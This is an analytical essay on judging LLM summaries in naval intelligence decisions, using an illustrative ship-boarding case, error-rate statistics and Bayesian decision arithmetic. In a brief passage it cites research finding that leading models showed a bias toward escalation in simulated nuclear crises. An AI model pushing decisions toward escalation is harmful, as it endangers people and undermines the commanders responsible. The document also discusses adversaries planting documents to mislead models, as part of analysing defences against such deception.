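People who watch for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, a decline that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls well documented. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports a similar effect with a mock AI that drew boxes around target letters in an image. As the boxes became more accurate, participants performed better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. When the boxes were inaccurate, participants who noticed searched the images thoroughly.

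A staff checker should be suspicious of every allegation of rare cargo, because most are false. But the same checker spends most nights on routine claims that are nearly all true, and may treat the claim about the *Corvina* like one of them. The first ten mammograms influenced the radiologists in the same way, but much faster.

It also weakens the error caps in the previous section, which rely on random checks of high-scoring claims, where false claims should be scarcest. Suppose checkers miss half of the false claims among the high-scoring ones and catch all of them elsewhere. The threshold then rises too rarely, and under a 5% cap the actual error rate settles at about 9.5%, although the staff's records still show 5%.

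### What this does to the *Corvina* check

The officer with a 31% probability would lose 18.75 on average by leaving the ship alone. The next table shows what happens if the staff checks the allegation, which adds 2 to the loss, and boards whenever the check confirms it. The checker still confirms 95% of true allegations. Some of the rates come from the experiments with aircraft and mammograms, so they indicate only rough magnitudes.

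| False allegations that the checker passes | Probability after a confirmation | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (West Point cadets) | 84% | 8.6 |
| 10% (the ordinary check) | 81% | 9.8 |
| 18.2% (matched public) | 70% | 15.5 |
| 25% | 63% | 20.1 |
| 50% | 46% | 37.3 |
| 80.2% (inexperienced radiologists) | 35% | 58.1 |

Checking is worthwhile only if the checker confirms fewer than about 23% of false allegations. At 50%, even a confirmation leaves the probability below the action threshold, so an officer who knows the rate gains nothing from the check and wastes 2 units on it. An officer who still believed the rate was 10% would board after every confirmation. That mistake can waste far more than 2 units, and here it would make the expected loss about twice what it would be with no check.

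### Remedies and their evidence

A staff can estimate its false-confirmation rate by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many its checkers find. Planting errors may also keep checkers alert by making errors less rare. The letter-search results make this second benefit plausible, but it has not been tested directly in intelligence work. Planted errors also tend to be too frequent. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used 127 of them to compare human readers with AI models, and warns that they were denser and less varied than real errors. Of 800 real reports, 14.6% contained an error, most often an omission. A staff should therefore plant omissions as well as fabrications, space them out, and keep a reliable list of them so that nobody acts on a planted error.

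Reading the source before the summary gives an officer an independent view to compare it with. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, recommend thinking about a problem before asking a model, after watching an Army War College wargame in July 2025. A team there adopted an AI-generated plan that ignored resource limits. Half an hour later the players noticed the flaw, but one still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, so delaying its use was evidently not enough. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also want planners to make models fail in training to learn the models' weaknesses. Reading every source first would cancel the time saved by the summary, but an officer could first read just the passage on which a boarding depends.

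The evidence on showing reasons instead of a confidence score is mixed. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the gap between AI and human sources by making participants more willing to act on the AI's information, which is an improvement only if the information is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A link that opens the port contact's note at the right sentence should therefore help more than a paragraph giving the model's reasons for treating the allegation as true. A citation without such a link may even do harm, since Ryser and colleagues cite evidence that people trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated.

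Warnings and training seem to help somewhat. In a simulated medical task with non-experts, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, found that greater training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). That effect is huge, but the sample is very small. The results for very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study also show that expertise has limits.

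Feedback on outcomes, which should be the most natural remedy, is distorted because a staff sees only some outcomes. It learns what was aboard the ships it boarded but usually hears nothing more about the ones it left alone. Routine claims are also easier to confirm, so the feedback that arrives quickly will mostly be about successes. Half of the participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said hallucinations had not changed their trust at all. A command could correct some of the distortion by investigating a random sample of the claims it set aside, though this takes checkers away from live decisions.

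### Measured rates and changing behaviour

A Bayesian can accept all of these findings. If people pass half of all false claims, the staff should put 50% into the formula and look for a better check. Measuring the rate well enough need not take long. A checker who passed 23% of false claims would catch 12 planted errors in a row only about 4% of the time, so a staff whose checker catches all 12 can be fairly confident that the check is worth making, at least for errors like the planted ones. If the checker misses one, the staff would need about 19 planted errors in total for similar confidence.

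Opponents reply that adopting a rule based on the false-confirmation rate may change that rate. Suppose checkers confirm 10% of false allegations in a trial, and the command then orders a check before every boarding. Analysts may take less care with their summaries, knowing that somebody will check them. Checkers may hurry because there are more claims, and commanders may treat the checker's signature as permission. If the false-confirmation rate rises to 30% and the staff still boards after every confirmation, the expected loss for the *Corvina* at 31% becomes 23.6. Leaving the ship alone without a check would have a lower expected loss, 18.75, even though the trial was honest and the arithmetic correct.

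The flight crews and the letter-search participants both behaved differently when the machine changed, which gives this objection some support. But the objection applies just as much to a fixed rule, and a command that never measures its checkers will not find out if they become careless. Continuous testing partly answers it. If the staff plants errors at a steady rate, its checkers keep meeting false claims even when the model improves, which should make their behaviour more stable and easier to measure. The staff would have to keep planting errors for as long as it relied on the result, and start a new count whenever it changed the model, the workload or the rule.

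## Whether an error rate can be known for the topic at hand

A staff can plant errors to measure how often its checkers miss a false claim, but it also needs to know how often the model writes one. Published tests have found that this rate differs greatly between subjects, so one figure cannot cover them all.

### Facts from memory

Some of the largest differences come from tests in which the model has no document to work from. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for academic references in four fields and searched for each reference in three databases. The share with no good match was 26.6% in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to AI research being widely available on the open web, where models pick it up in training, while structural engineers publish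 mainly in subscription journals.

A single error rate for a broad field such as mental health can hide equally large differences between topics. Naser cites an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less well-known disorders.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also tested memory, using short factual questions on 42 topics. Models had no tools and could decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a newer version with harder questions, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46, so error rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current models.

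Differences between subjects may last longer. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Artificial Analysis presents its latest results by domain as a colour chart with a separate scale for each domain, so readers can find the best model for law but can't tell whether models make more mistakes in law than in medicine.

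The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, among those it failed to answer correctly. Grok 4 was right on 39% of the 2025 questions and had a hallucination rate of 64%, so it was wrong on 0.64 × 61%, or 39%, of all questions. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%. But it fabricated the largest share of references in Naser's test, 56.8%. Much of the difference may be due to the model being told that it could decline.

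### Summaries of supplied documents

A staff usually gives the model documents, so tests of summarising are closer to its work. The software company Vectara asks models to summarise an article using nothing else, then checks each summary with its own automatic detector. In late 2025 it replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer or more technical, and the error rates rose. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had errors in 3.3% of its summaries, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had errors in 13.6%. Rates differed between subjects such as law, medicine and sport, and were higher for long or complex articles.

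Newer models still make such errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from early 2026 with human writers on five sets of documents. Human summaries were more faithful to their sources on average, although readers found the summaries from two models more coherent. The models' ranking changed from one set to the next.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) is the study whose task comes closest to writing a military situation report. Two DeepSeek models wrote daily disaster reports from social media posts, and Kumar compared these with the reports that aid organisations published on the same day. The models' reports contained 11.0% of the official figures for Cyclone Idai, 8.9% for Hurricane Maria and 5.4% for Hurricane Irma. Most of the missing figures had never appeared in the posts, so a better model could not have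 found them. A staff that checked such a report against its sources would find few mistakes but would still lack about nine-tenths of the official figures.

Models that search the web for their own sources also do better on some subjects than on others. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that three such models gave in 32 fields. The share of links that led nowhere ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. When the models could use a simple link checker, fewer than 1% of their links were confirmed dead, though a working link doesn't prove the sentence next to it.

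| Task | What the model works from | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Academic references | Memory | A reference with no good match in three databases |
| Short factual questions | Memory | A wrong answer |
| Answers with web links | Web search | A link that leads nowhere |
| Article summaries | A supplied article | A summary that an automatic detector rejects |
| Disaster reports | A day's social media posts | An official figure missing from the report |

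### Disputes over what counts as an error

Part of the variation comes from the scoring. When Naser also accepted looser matches, the models' rates fell from 11–57% to 9–24%, and Kimi K2.5 dropped from sixth place to last. More than half of the references counted as fabricated were probably real papers with garbled details. Such errors might not matter to an officer who only wants to find the paper, but they would matter if the garbled detail were the identity of a ship.

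Pawar and colleagues use a strict definition of error for summaries, which includes dropped qualifiers and over-generalisation. They also count a summary as wrong if either of two automatic checks flags a fault, which can only raise the measured error rate.

People often apply a looser standard without intending to. *Averaging Bias* (2026) lists partly false sentences that human annotators had marked as faithful. According to one, the United States might take military action whatever the outcome of a round of meetings, but in the source, there would first be one more attempt to restore inspections. A commander would probably consider that the most important error in the document.

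Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined disputed labels in two well-known sets of summaries. Where two models agreed with each other but not with the original human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. The adjudicators were members of the research team and could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Replacing people with models does not easily solve the problem, because *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some models report too many errors and others too few.

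Even careful judges need to know whether to check a claim against its source or against the world. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries of science news scored below the models' average when only the source counted. The human scores recovered when outside knowledge counted too, because the writers had added correct background. A staff has to choose one definition of error and keep to it, preferably one that concerns the decision, such as "a mistake that could change whether we board". It then can't use a published error rate based on a different definition.

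A single error rate also combines different kinds of mistake. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for handling statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims.

### Why a measured rate goes out of date

A new model can be better or worse than the old one. In Naser's test, the share of fabricated references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models, a staff may never build a long record on any one model.

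New events are also harder for models. All ten models fabricated more when Naser asked for recent references than for classic ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Supplying a document about the event should help, but findings from one event may not apply to the next. As scored by one of Kumar's automatic judges, the models' reports covered displaced people much less often than official reports did after Cyclone Idai, but about as often after Hurricanes Irma and Maria. A study of Idai alone would have suggested that social media posts cannot supply this information.

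The evidence on whether errors vary by language is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that factual accuracy varied across the 24 languages of a set of EU legal documents, roughly in line with how much text exists in each. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found no significant difference between languages in the kinds of error, but it covered only two. A staff that reads translated intercepts should probably keep a separate record for each language until it has reason to merge them.

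Deliberate deception is the least studied cause of error. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a standard for verified intelligence in which every claim has a traceable source and an analyst checks for errors and adversarial content. None of the papers it covers shows an LLM system fully meeting that standard. There seems to be no published error rate for summaries of material that an adversary wrote to mislead the model.

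### The harm done by a pooled rate

Suppose a staff receives 100 summaries, 90 on familiar topics with a 1% error rate and 10 on unfamiliar topics with a 20% rate. Acting on an error has a loss of 50, and a perfect check has a loss of 2, so checking pays when the error rate is above 2 / 50, or 4%. (This example and the other worked examples below are illustrative.)

In 100 summaries, the staff can expect 0.9 errors on familiar topics and 2 on unfamiliar ones, a pooled rate of 2.9%. That is below the 4% threshold for checking, so an officer who knows only the pooled rate will never order a check.

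| Policy | Loss from checks | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| Check the 10 unfamiliar summaries | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Check all 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The pooled rate is correct, but relying on it more than doubles the loss. It can also lead the officer to check too much. If 20 of the 100 summaries were on unfamiliar topics, the pooled rate would be 4.8% and the officer would check all 100, for a loss of 200. Checking only those 20 would reduce the loss to 80.

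Relying on the old 2.9% error rate does the most damage when the mix of familiar and unfamiliar summaries changes suddenly. If a crisis makes half of the summaries unfamiliar, checking nothing has an expected loss of 525, compared with 125 for checking the unfamiliar half. The old rate was accurate for quieter months, and the model is no worse than it was then.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights each type of task by how often users need it. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the first type and the rest of the second, it would be right 87% of the time. With the reverse mix, it would be right 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the mix matters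 much less.

### Estimating a rate from a few checks

To treat topics separately, the staff needs an estimate for each, often from very few checks. The standard Bayesian tool is the *beta-binomial model*. It assumes that each summary on a topic has the same unknown chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The staff expresses its starting belief about that chance as a *beta distribution*, which has the same effect as a number of imaginary earlier checks. The estimate is then:

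> (prior mean × weight + errors found) / (weight + checks made)

The weight is the number of imaginary checks. Suppose the staff starts with a mean of 4% and a weight of 25, as if it had already found one error in 25 checks. If 20 real checks find no errors, the estimate falls to 1 / 45, or 2.2%, and the staff can stop checking every summary. If they find one, the estimate rises to 2 / 45, or 4.4%, which is just above the threshold, so the staff should continue. If they find three, it rises to 4 / 45, or 8.9%, and the staff should also continue.

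With an estimated error rate of 2.2%, there is still a 17% chance that the true rate is above 4%. The staff can stop checking anyway, because the expected loss on the next summary depends only on the mean.

Someone who rejects the staff's prior will want more evidence. Without a prior, it takes 74 error-free checks to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4%, because 0.96 multiplied by itself 74 times is just under 0.05. If one check finds an error, the staff needs 117 in all. If ten in every hundred summaries are unfamiliar, even 74 checks would take 740 summaries, and those ten may cover several topics. The prior lowers the number from 74 to 50, so rejecting it means refusing to count it as 24 error-free checks.

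Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues handle such disputes with a range of priors. Suppose the officers agree on a weight of 25 but put the prior mean anywhere from 2% to 10%. After 20 clean checks, their estimates run from 1.1% to 5.6%, so they still disagree about whether to keep checking. After 38, all the estimates are below 4%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) similarly recommends that model testers keep adding samples until the range of plausible rates is narrow enough.

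The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) had groups of models judge the same items and found that the groups tended to be almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong about each item. If their errors had been independent, the number of correct judgements per item would have clustered around the average. Summaries can also share a cause of error, so 20 checks on summaries of one port contact's notes may give only as much information as a few independent checks.

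### Borrowing from other topics

Five checks on a topic are little evidence of its error rate, but the staff may have hundreds of checks on related topics. *Partial pooling* uses those related checks to set the prior for the topic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give related subjects, such as programming in Python and in C++, a shared prior, so a result in one changes the estimate for the other. They treat distant subjects, such as coding and law, as independent.

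The weight of the shared prior depends on how similar the error rates of the known topics are. It should be large if the rates all lie between 3% and 5%, and small if some are near zero and others near 20%. The next table shows the effect on a topic with five checks when the average error rate for related topics is 4%.

| Weight of the shared prior | Estimate after no errors | Estimate after one error |
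|---|---|---|
| 2 (topics differ greatly) | 1.1% | 15.4% |
| 25 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 200 (topics are nearly alike) | 3.9% | 4.4% |

With no checks on the new topic, the estimated error rate is 4% whatever the weight, because it is the average of the other topics. The weight still affects the probability that the new topic's rate is above 20%, which is about 7% with a weight of 2, 0.5% with a weight of 25, and practically zero with a weight of 200.

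Estimating a model's error rate on a new topic from its error rates on old ones treats the new topic as a random draw from the same pool. That is reasonable if a staff responsible for ten ports adds an eleventh. It is much less reasonable for nuclear components on a Chinese freighter, because topics like that reach a commander when something unusual has apparently happened, and that is when a model is least likely to have been trained on similar material.

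### Giving old checks less weight

If error rates change, a long record can be worse than a short one. Suppose a staff makes 20 random checks a month on a topic with a 1% error rate, and an update to the model then raises the rate to 10%. If the staff has two years of checks and counts them all equally, its estimate will typically take a year to reach 4%. If it *discounts* the record by multiplying all the old counts by 0.8 each month, the estimate will typically pass 4% in the second month. However, the discounted record is never worth more than 100 checks, no matter how long the staff keeps it.

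*Change-point detection* estimates the chance that the error rate has jumped. Suppose the staff thinks that in any month there is a 5% chance of a jump from 1% to 10%, and it finds two errors in this month's 20 checks. That result is 18 times as probable after a jump as without one, so the chance of a jump rises from 5% to 49%. The estimated error rate is then 5.4%, and the staff should go back to checking every summary. If the staff had found only one error, the chance of a jump would be 8% and the estimated error rate 1.7%.

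After a known change, such as a new model, the staff should check every summary at first rather than wait for errors to appear. If a new model has an even chance of being a bad one, the estimated error rate is already 5.5% before any summary is checked. Eight checks in a row without an error would bring the estimate below 4%.

Neither method helps much on a rare topic. A staff that receives two summaries a month on such a topic might need half a year to notice that one in five is wrong.

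### Checks made to learn

In the example of 100 summaries, a 1% error rate doesn't justify checking the 90 familiar ones, but without any checks nobody would notice if the rate rose to 20%.

Suppose the staff checks nine of the 90 at random and, if it finds any error, checks all 90 in the next batch. If the error rate is still 1%, this policy adds about 25 to the expected loss, and about half of that comes from false alarms. If the rate has jumped to 20%, the policy saves about 695. The policy is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a jump is above roughly 3.5% per batch. This threshold is lower if the jump would otherwise go unnoticed for longer.

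Checkers have to select summaries at random, because the usual ways of choosing what to check distort the recorded error rate. Suppose 70 of 100 summaries cite documents that checkers can open at once, and 1% of these summaries are wrong. The other 30 rely on sources that are hard to reach, and 15% of them are wrong. Busy checkers will tend to choose from the first group and report an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 5.2%, which is high enough to make checking worthwhile.

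Checking only suspicious summaries makes the model's error rate look higher than it is. A staff can still use these checks if it keeps them separate from its random checks. The staff also has to correct for errors that its checkers miss.

### Which topic a claim belongs to

Before using any of these methods, somebody has to decide which past summaries count as similar. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*. Suppose an officer wants to put the allegation about the *Corvina* into a report where an error again has a loss of 50. The allegation belongs to at least three groups in the staff's records, and each leads to a different answer. The estimates use the earlier prior of 4% with a weight of 25.

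| Group | Checks | Errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about ships' manifests | 200 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Claims from port contacts | 20 | 1 | 4.4% |
| Claims about prohibited cargo | 15 | 3 | 10% |

The error rates in the second and third groups justify checking, but the rate in the first does not. The ideal group would be claims from port contacts about prohibited cargo on a manifest, but the staff may have no examples of such claims. In general, a narrower group is more relevant but contains less evidence.

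More data would not solve the problem. Rao and colleagues found that the share of dead links could vary more within an academic field than between fields, so even a huge record for "medicine" could mislead someone asking about one disease. A more complex statistical model could use all three groups at once, but somebody would still have to choose which features of a claim to include. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let the person assessing the model decide how to divide it into subjects.

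The critics' best argument against a Bayesian estimate for a new topic is that it depends on which group of past claims an officer uses for comparison. Two honest officers can apply the same formula to the same records and disagree about whether to check a claim, and a less honest officer can choose the group that gives the desired answer. A command can prevent such manipulation by defining the groups before claims arrive and using the highest estimated error rate when a claim fits several. This rule will lead to some needless checks, but it will stop officers from avoiding a check by grouping an allegation of nuclear smuggling with routine manifests.

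### An adversary who knows what goes unchecked

An adversary can also cause errors deliberately, where the staff does not check. Suppose a staff has made 1,000 checks on port calls and found no errors. The beta-binomial estimate of the error rate is then about 0.1%, and the staff stops checking them. An adversary who discovers this can plant a false port record when it matters most. The earlier checks were accurate, but they covered a period when nobody was trying to deceive the model. A patient adversary might even have supplied some of the error-free documents.

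Random checks help here if getting caught does the adversary some harm. Suppose a false claim that gets past the staff is worth 1 to the adversary, while losing the agent who planted it costs 3. If the staff checks a random share r of such claims, the adversary's average gain from planting one is:

> 1 × (1 − r) − 3 × r

This is negative when r is above 25%. The staff might therefore have to check a quarter of the claims on a topic where it has recorded almost no errors. If the false claim is on an anonymous web page that the adversary can lose without much harm, random checks won't deter the adversary, and the staff needs to check every claim that depends on such a page.

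These checks have to concern the world, because comparing a summary with a planted document would only confirm the lie.

### What a staff can claim about a new topic

A staff that has never checked summaries on a topic has not measured the error rate for that topic. It can say, for example, that it has no checks on this topic, that error rates on eight related topics ranged from 1% to 20%, and that it does not know which of them this topic most resembles. That is more useful to a commander than "about 4%", which sounds like a measurement of this topic but is only an average of the others.

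The range of possible error rates is often enough to decide whether to check. If the rate is between 1% and 20% and a perfect check incurs a loss of 2, checking is never justified when an error would incur a loss below 10 and always justified when that loss would be above 200. The staff needs a better estimate of the rate only when the loss from an error falls between those two values. The first few checks on the new topic are then especially valuable because they also inform later decisions.

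For the *Corvina* with a 1% prior, a perfect check was the best choice whether the model's rate of false allegations was 2% or 10%.

To justify boarding without a check, a staff would have to show much more about the model, namely that such allegations are true more than 98% of the time. Without a prior, showing this with 95% confidence would take 149 allegations of the same kind, all proved true. No staff is likely to have that record for nuclear components on freighters, and an update to the model could make it obsolete.

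## Whether military losses can be put into numbers

Even a perfect record of the model's errors would not tell a staff whether to board the *Corvina*. The thresholds for boarding, checking and setting aside come from three losses that the commander chose: 100 for boarding a harmless ship, 60 for missing a shipment and 2 for a check. If nobody can defend those numbers, the thresholds are worth little. (They are illustrative, as are all the other *Corvina* figures and worked examples in this section.)

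### Losses with no common unit

In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. The Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reports that US warships and planes tracked the ship while diplomats spent days looking for a Gulf port that would let it dock. A Saudi-led inspection of its 600 containers found neither chemical. *Spy vs Spy* (2018), an account from the diplomatic history association ADST, says that the supposedly "solid gold" intelligence had gone straight to the President and that the suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens.

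The Los Angeles Times article *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that China demanded a formal apology and $13 million. The money is easier to count than the other losses. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the failure would make everyone "super-cautious" about the next suspicious cargo. Chinese media later cited the episode as a reason for building a national rival to GPS, a consequence that nobody estimating losses in July 1993 would have included.

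Critics of decision analysis say that deaths, escalation and lost surprise can't be added up because they have no common unit. Their best evidence comes from the law of war, which requires attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes an experiment in which 289 academic experts, 234 US and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens responded to two wartime scenarios. Neither the experts nor the officers agreed on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could supply the coefficient that converts military value into permitted casualties, but the experts couldn't.

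The paper, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), adds that experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the factors that should matter. They apparently knew which factors to weigh but not how much of one should offset another. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

A commander's numbers may also be unstable. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), people often construct their preferences while deciding, and those preferences are probably least stable where people have no experience to learn from. Few commanders have boarded a ship wrongly suspected of carrying nuclear components. The same report cites a review of RAND's war games in the 1950s, which found that games with detached, quantitative language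 were more likely to end in nuclear use than games with emotional realism and ethical considerations. That comparison doesn't prove that the language caused the difference, but it is a good reason to keep a description of the loss, such as "two sailors dead", next to the number.

### The ratio behind every checking policy

Decision analysts reply that a staff weighs these losses whether or not it writes them down. A staff that boards ships when the probability of a shipment is 81% and leaves them alone when it is 46% is acting as if a mistaken boarding were between 0.9 and 4.3 times as bad as a missed shipment. The time a staff spends checking also implies a weighting. If 2% of claims are false and an hour's check of each claim catches 90% of the false ones, a command that checks every claim spends about 56 hours for each error it catches. It is acting as if the average error were at least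 as bad as 56 hours of lost work.

Doctors use the same reasoning. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of serious prostate cancer is above 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*).

Once the ratio of losses is written down, other people can dispute it. After the *Yinhe* inspection, a senior official told the Los Angeles Times that it did not matter whether the chemicals had been aboard, as long as people noticed that the United States would act. That remark implies that a false accusation has a loss near zero, in which case almost any allegation is enough to act on. If that number had been written down, colleagues could have challenged it before the warships set out. Instead, the remark became public only after the search had failed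 to find the chemicals.

I think this reply defeats the claim that losses can't be compared, since staffs compare them every night, but it doesn't show that they compare them well. A command that checks supply memos but boards ships on the basis of unchecked summaries isn't weighing its losses in a consistent ratio, and the arithmetic can't determine which habit it should change.

### Asking a commander for ratios

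A commander doesn't have to price a life or a diplomatic crisis in any absolute unit. Because only ratios matter, the three losses for the *Corvina* reduce to two numbers. Vickers and colleagues get at such ratios by asking about counts, such as how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one real case. A staff officer could ask the commander:

- How many ships would you have us check to find one real shipment?
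- How many checks would you order to prevent one boarding of a harmless ship?

If the answers are 30 and 50, the staff can calculate all the earlier thresholds. They would set an allegation aside if its probability is below 1/30, or 3.3%, and act on it without checking if its probability is above 1 − 1/50, or 98%. When no check is possible, they would act above 50 / (50 + 30), or 62.5%.

A third question checks the answers to the first two: "If we board eight ships, how many harmless ones can you accept?" A commander whose answers are consistent will say three. Answering "one" sets the threshold at 87.5%, which makes a mistaken boarding seven times as bad as a missed shipment, so at least one answer has to change. The National Academies report that people can see a 90% chance of success much more favourably than a 10% chance of failure, so the officer should ask each question both ways. A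 book on nuclear risk edited by Scouras recommends formal methods of questioning experts to reduce such biases. It also helps to tell the commander what the answers imply, for example, "On these answers we would board when we are 63% sure. Would you?"

The commander should set the losses before any allegation arrives, and the analyst who estimates the probability should have no part in setting them. Otherwise an analyst who wants to board the ship can adjust whichever number is easier to change. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly recommends that commanders set the time, place and context for using AI decision aids, and prepare their forces to change the settings as their tolerance for risk changes. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that one named person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate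 targets.

Some losses are outside a commander's authority to judge. A naval officer can estimate the danger to a boarding party, but political leaders should estimate the harm to relations with China. The language model should not estimate any of the losses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which leading models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure.

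### How wrong the ratio can be

Often the staff doesn't need the ratio itself, only whether it is above or below a certain value. Boarding has the lower expected loss when:

> L(mistaken boarding) / L(missed shipment) < p / (1 − p)

After the ordinary check confirms the allegation, p is 81% and the right-hand side is about 4.3, so the staff should board only if a mistaken boarding is less than about 4.3 times as bad as a missed shipment. The commander set the losses at 100 for a mistaken boarding and 60 for a missed shipment, a ratio of about 1.7. Boarding would still be right if the commander had understated the harm of a mistaken boarding by a factor of 2.6.

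| What the staff knows | Probability | Board only if the ratio is below |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation, no check | 31% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary check does not confirm it | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| Ordinary check confirms it | 81% | 4.3 |
| Two independent ordinary checks confirm it | 98% | 41 |
| Stricter check confirms it | 98% | 43 |

Commanders with ratios of 1 and 4 disagree a great deal about the stakes, but both should board after one confirmation. A commander with a ratio of 10 should not. A stricter check is a better way to settle that dispute than an argument about the value of diplomacy. The break-even value is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it. It falls from 4.3 to 2.2 if the checker passes 20% of false allegations instead of 10%.

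The ordinary check is also worth ordering over a wide range of losses. At a probability of 31%, it was worth making whenever the loss from a mistaken boarding was between about 5 and 230 (ratios from about 0.08 to 3.8). Medical researchers plot this kind of result as a *decision curve*, which shows the benefit of each policy across a range of thresholds. Millard and Flach (2025) compare such curves with *cost curves*, which plot expected loss. A commander who refuses to name a single ratio might still agree to a range, and one policy may be best throughout it.

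### When one outcome is nuclear war

A range helps much less when one possible loss is enormous. Suppose nuclear war has a loss of 100 million on the *Corvina* scale. A one-in-a-million chance of it adds 100 to the expected loss, as much as the original loss from boarding a harmless ship. The effect on the decision depends on which outcome has that chance of leading to war.

| Outcome that could lead to war | Action threshold if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | Action threshold if it is 1 in 10,000 |
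|---|---|---|
| Boarding a harmless ship | 77% | 99.4% |
| Missing a shipment | 38% | 1% |
| Either mistake | 56% | 50% |
| Any boarding, whatever the cargo | Never board | Never board |

Nobody can measure these chances. The National Academies describe how a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear, for instance if US strikes on China's conventional missiles looked like an attack on its nuclear forces, but they do not estimate the risk. Boarding one freighter is many steps removed from such a war. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum 2018) reviews published estimates for other routes to war. One model of a US–Russian war caused by a false alarm gave an annual probability between 0.001% and 5% under one set of assumptions, a 5,000-fold range.

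The critics are therefore right that a guess about war can determine the decision, but the guess doesn't always favour restraint. If the cargo is nuclear components, missing it could also make a nuclear war more likely, so the choice requires comparing the two risks. Baum makes this argument about keeping missiles on high alert, which may deter an attack but may also make an accidental launch more likely. Settling that trade-off requires at least a rough estimate of how large each effect is.

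The case for checking is much stronger when either mistake could lead to war. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, a perfect check with a loss of 2 is worth making at any probability between 0.02% and 99.98%. But in the last row of the table, checking the cargo is worthless, because the staff should not board even if they are certain what the ship is carrying. So before anyone telephones the port, somebody senior has to decide whether boarding this country's ship is an option.

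### Choosing without a single probability

The probability may be as disputed as the losses. With a 1% prior, an allegation raised the probability to 31% if the model's rate of false allegations was 2%, and to 8% if the rate was 10%. Suppose the officer knows only that the rate is between 2% and 10%. The table gives the expected loss of three plans, including the loss from making the check.

| Plan | Ship is harmless | Probability 8% | Probability 31% | Ship is guilty |
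|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 100 | 91.7 | 68.8 | 0 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 60 |
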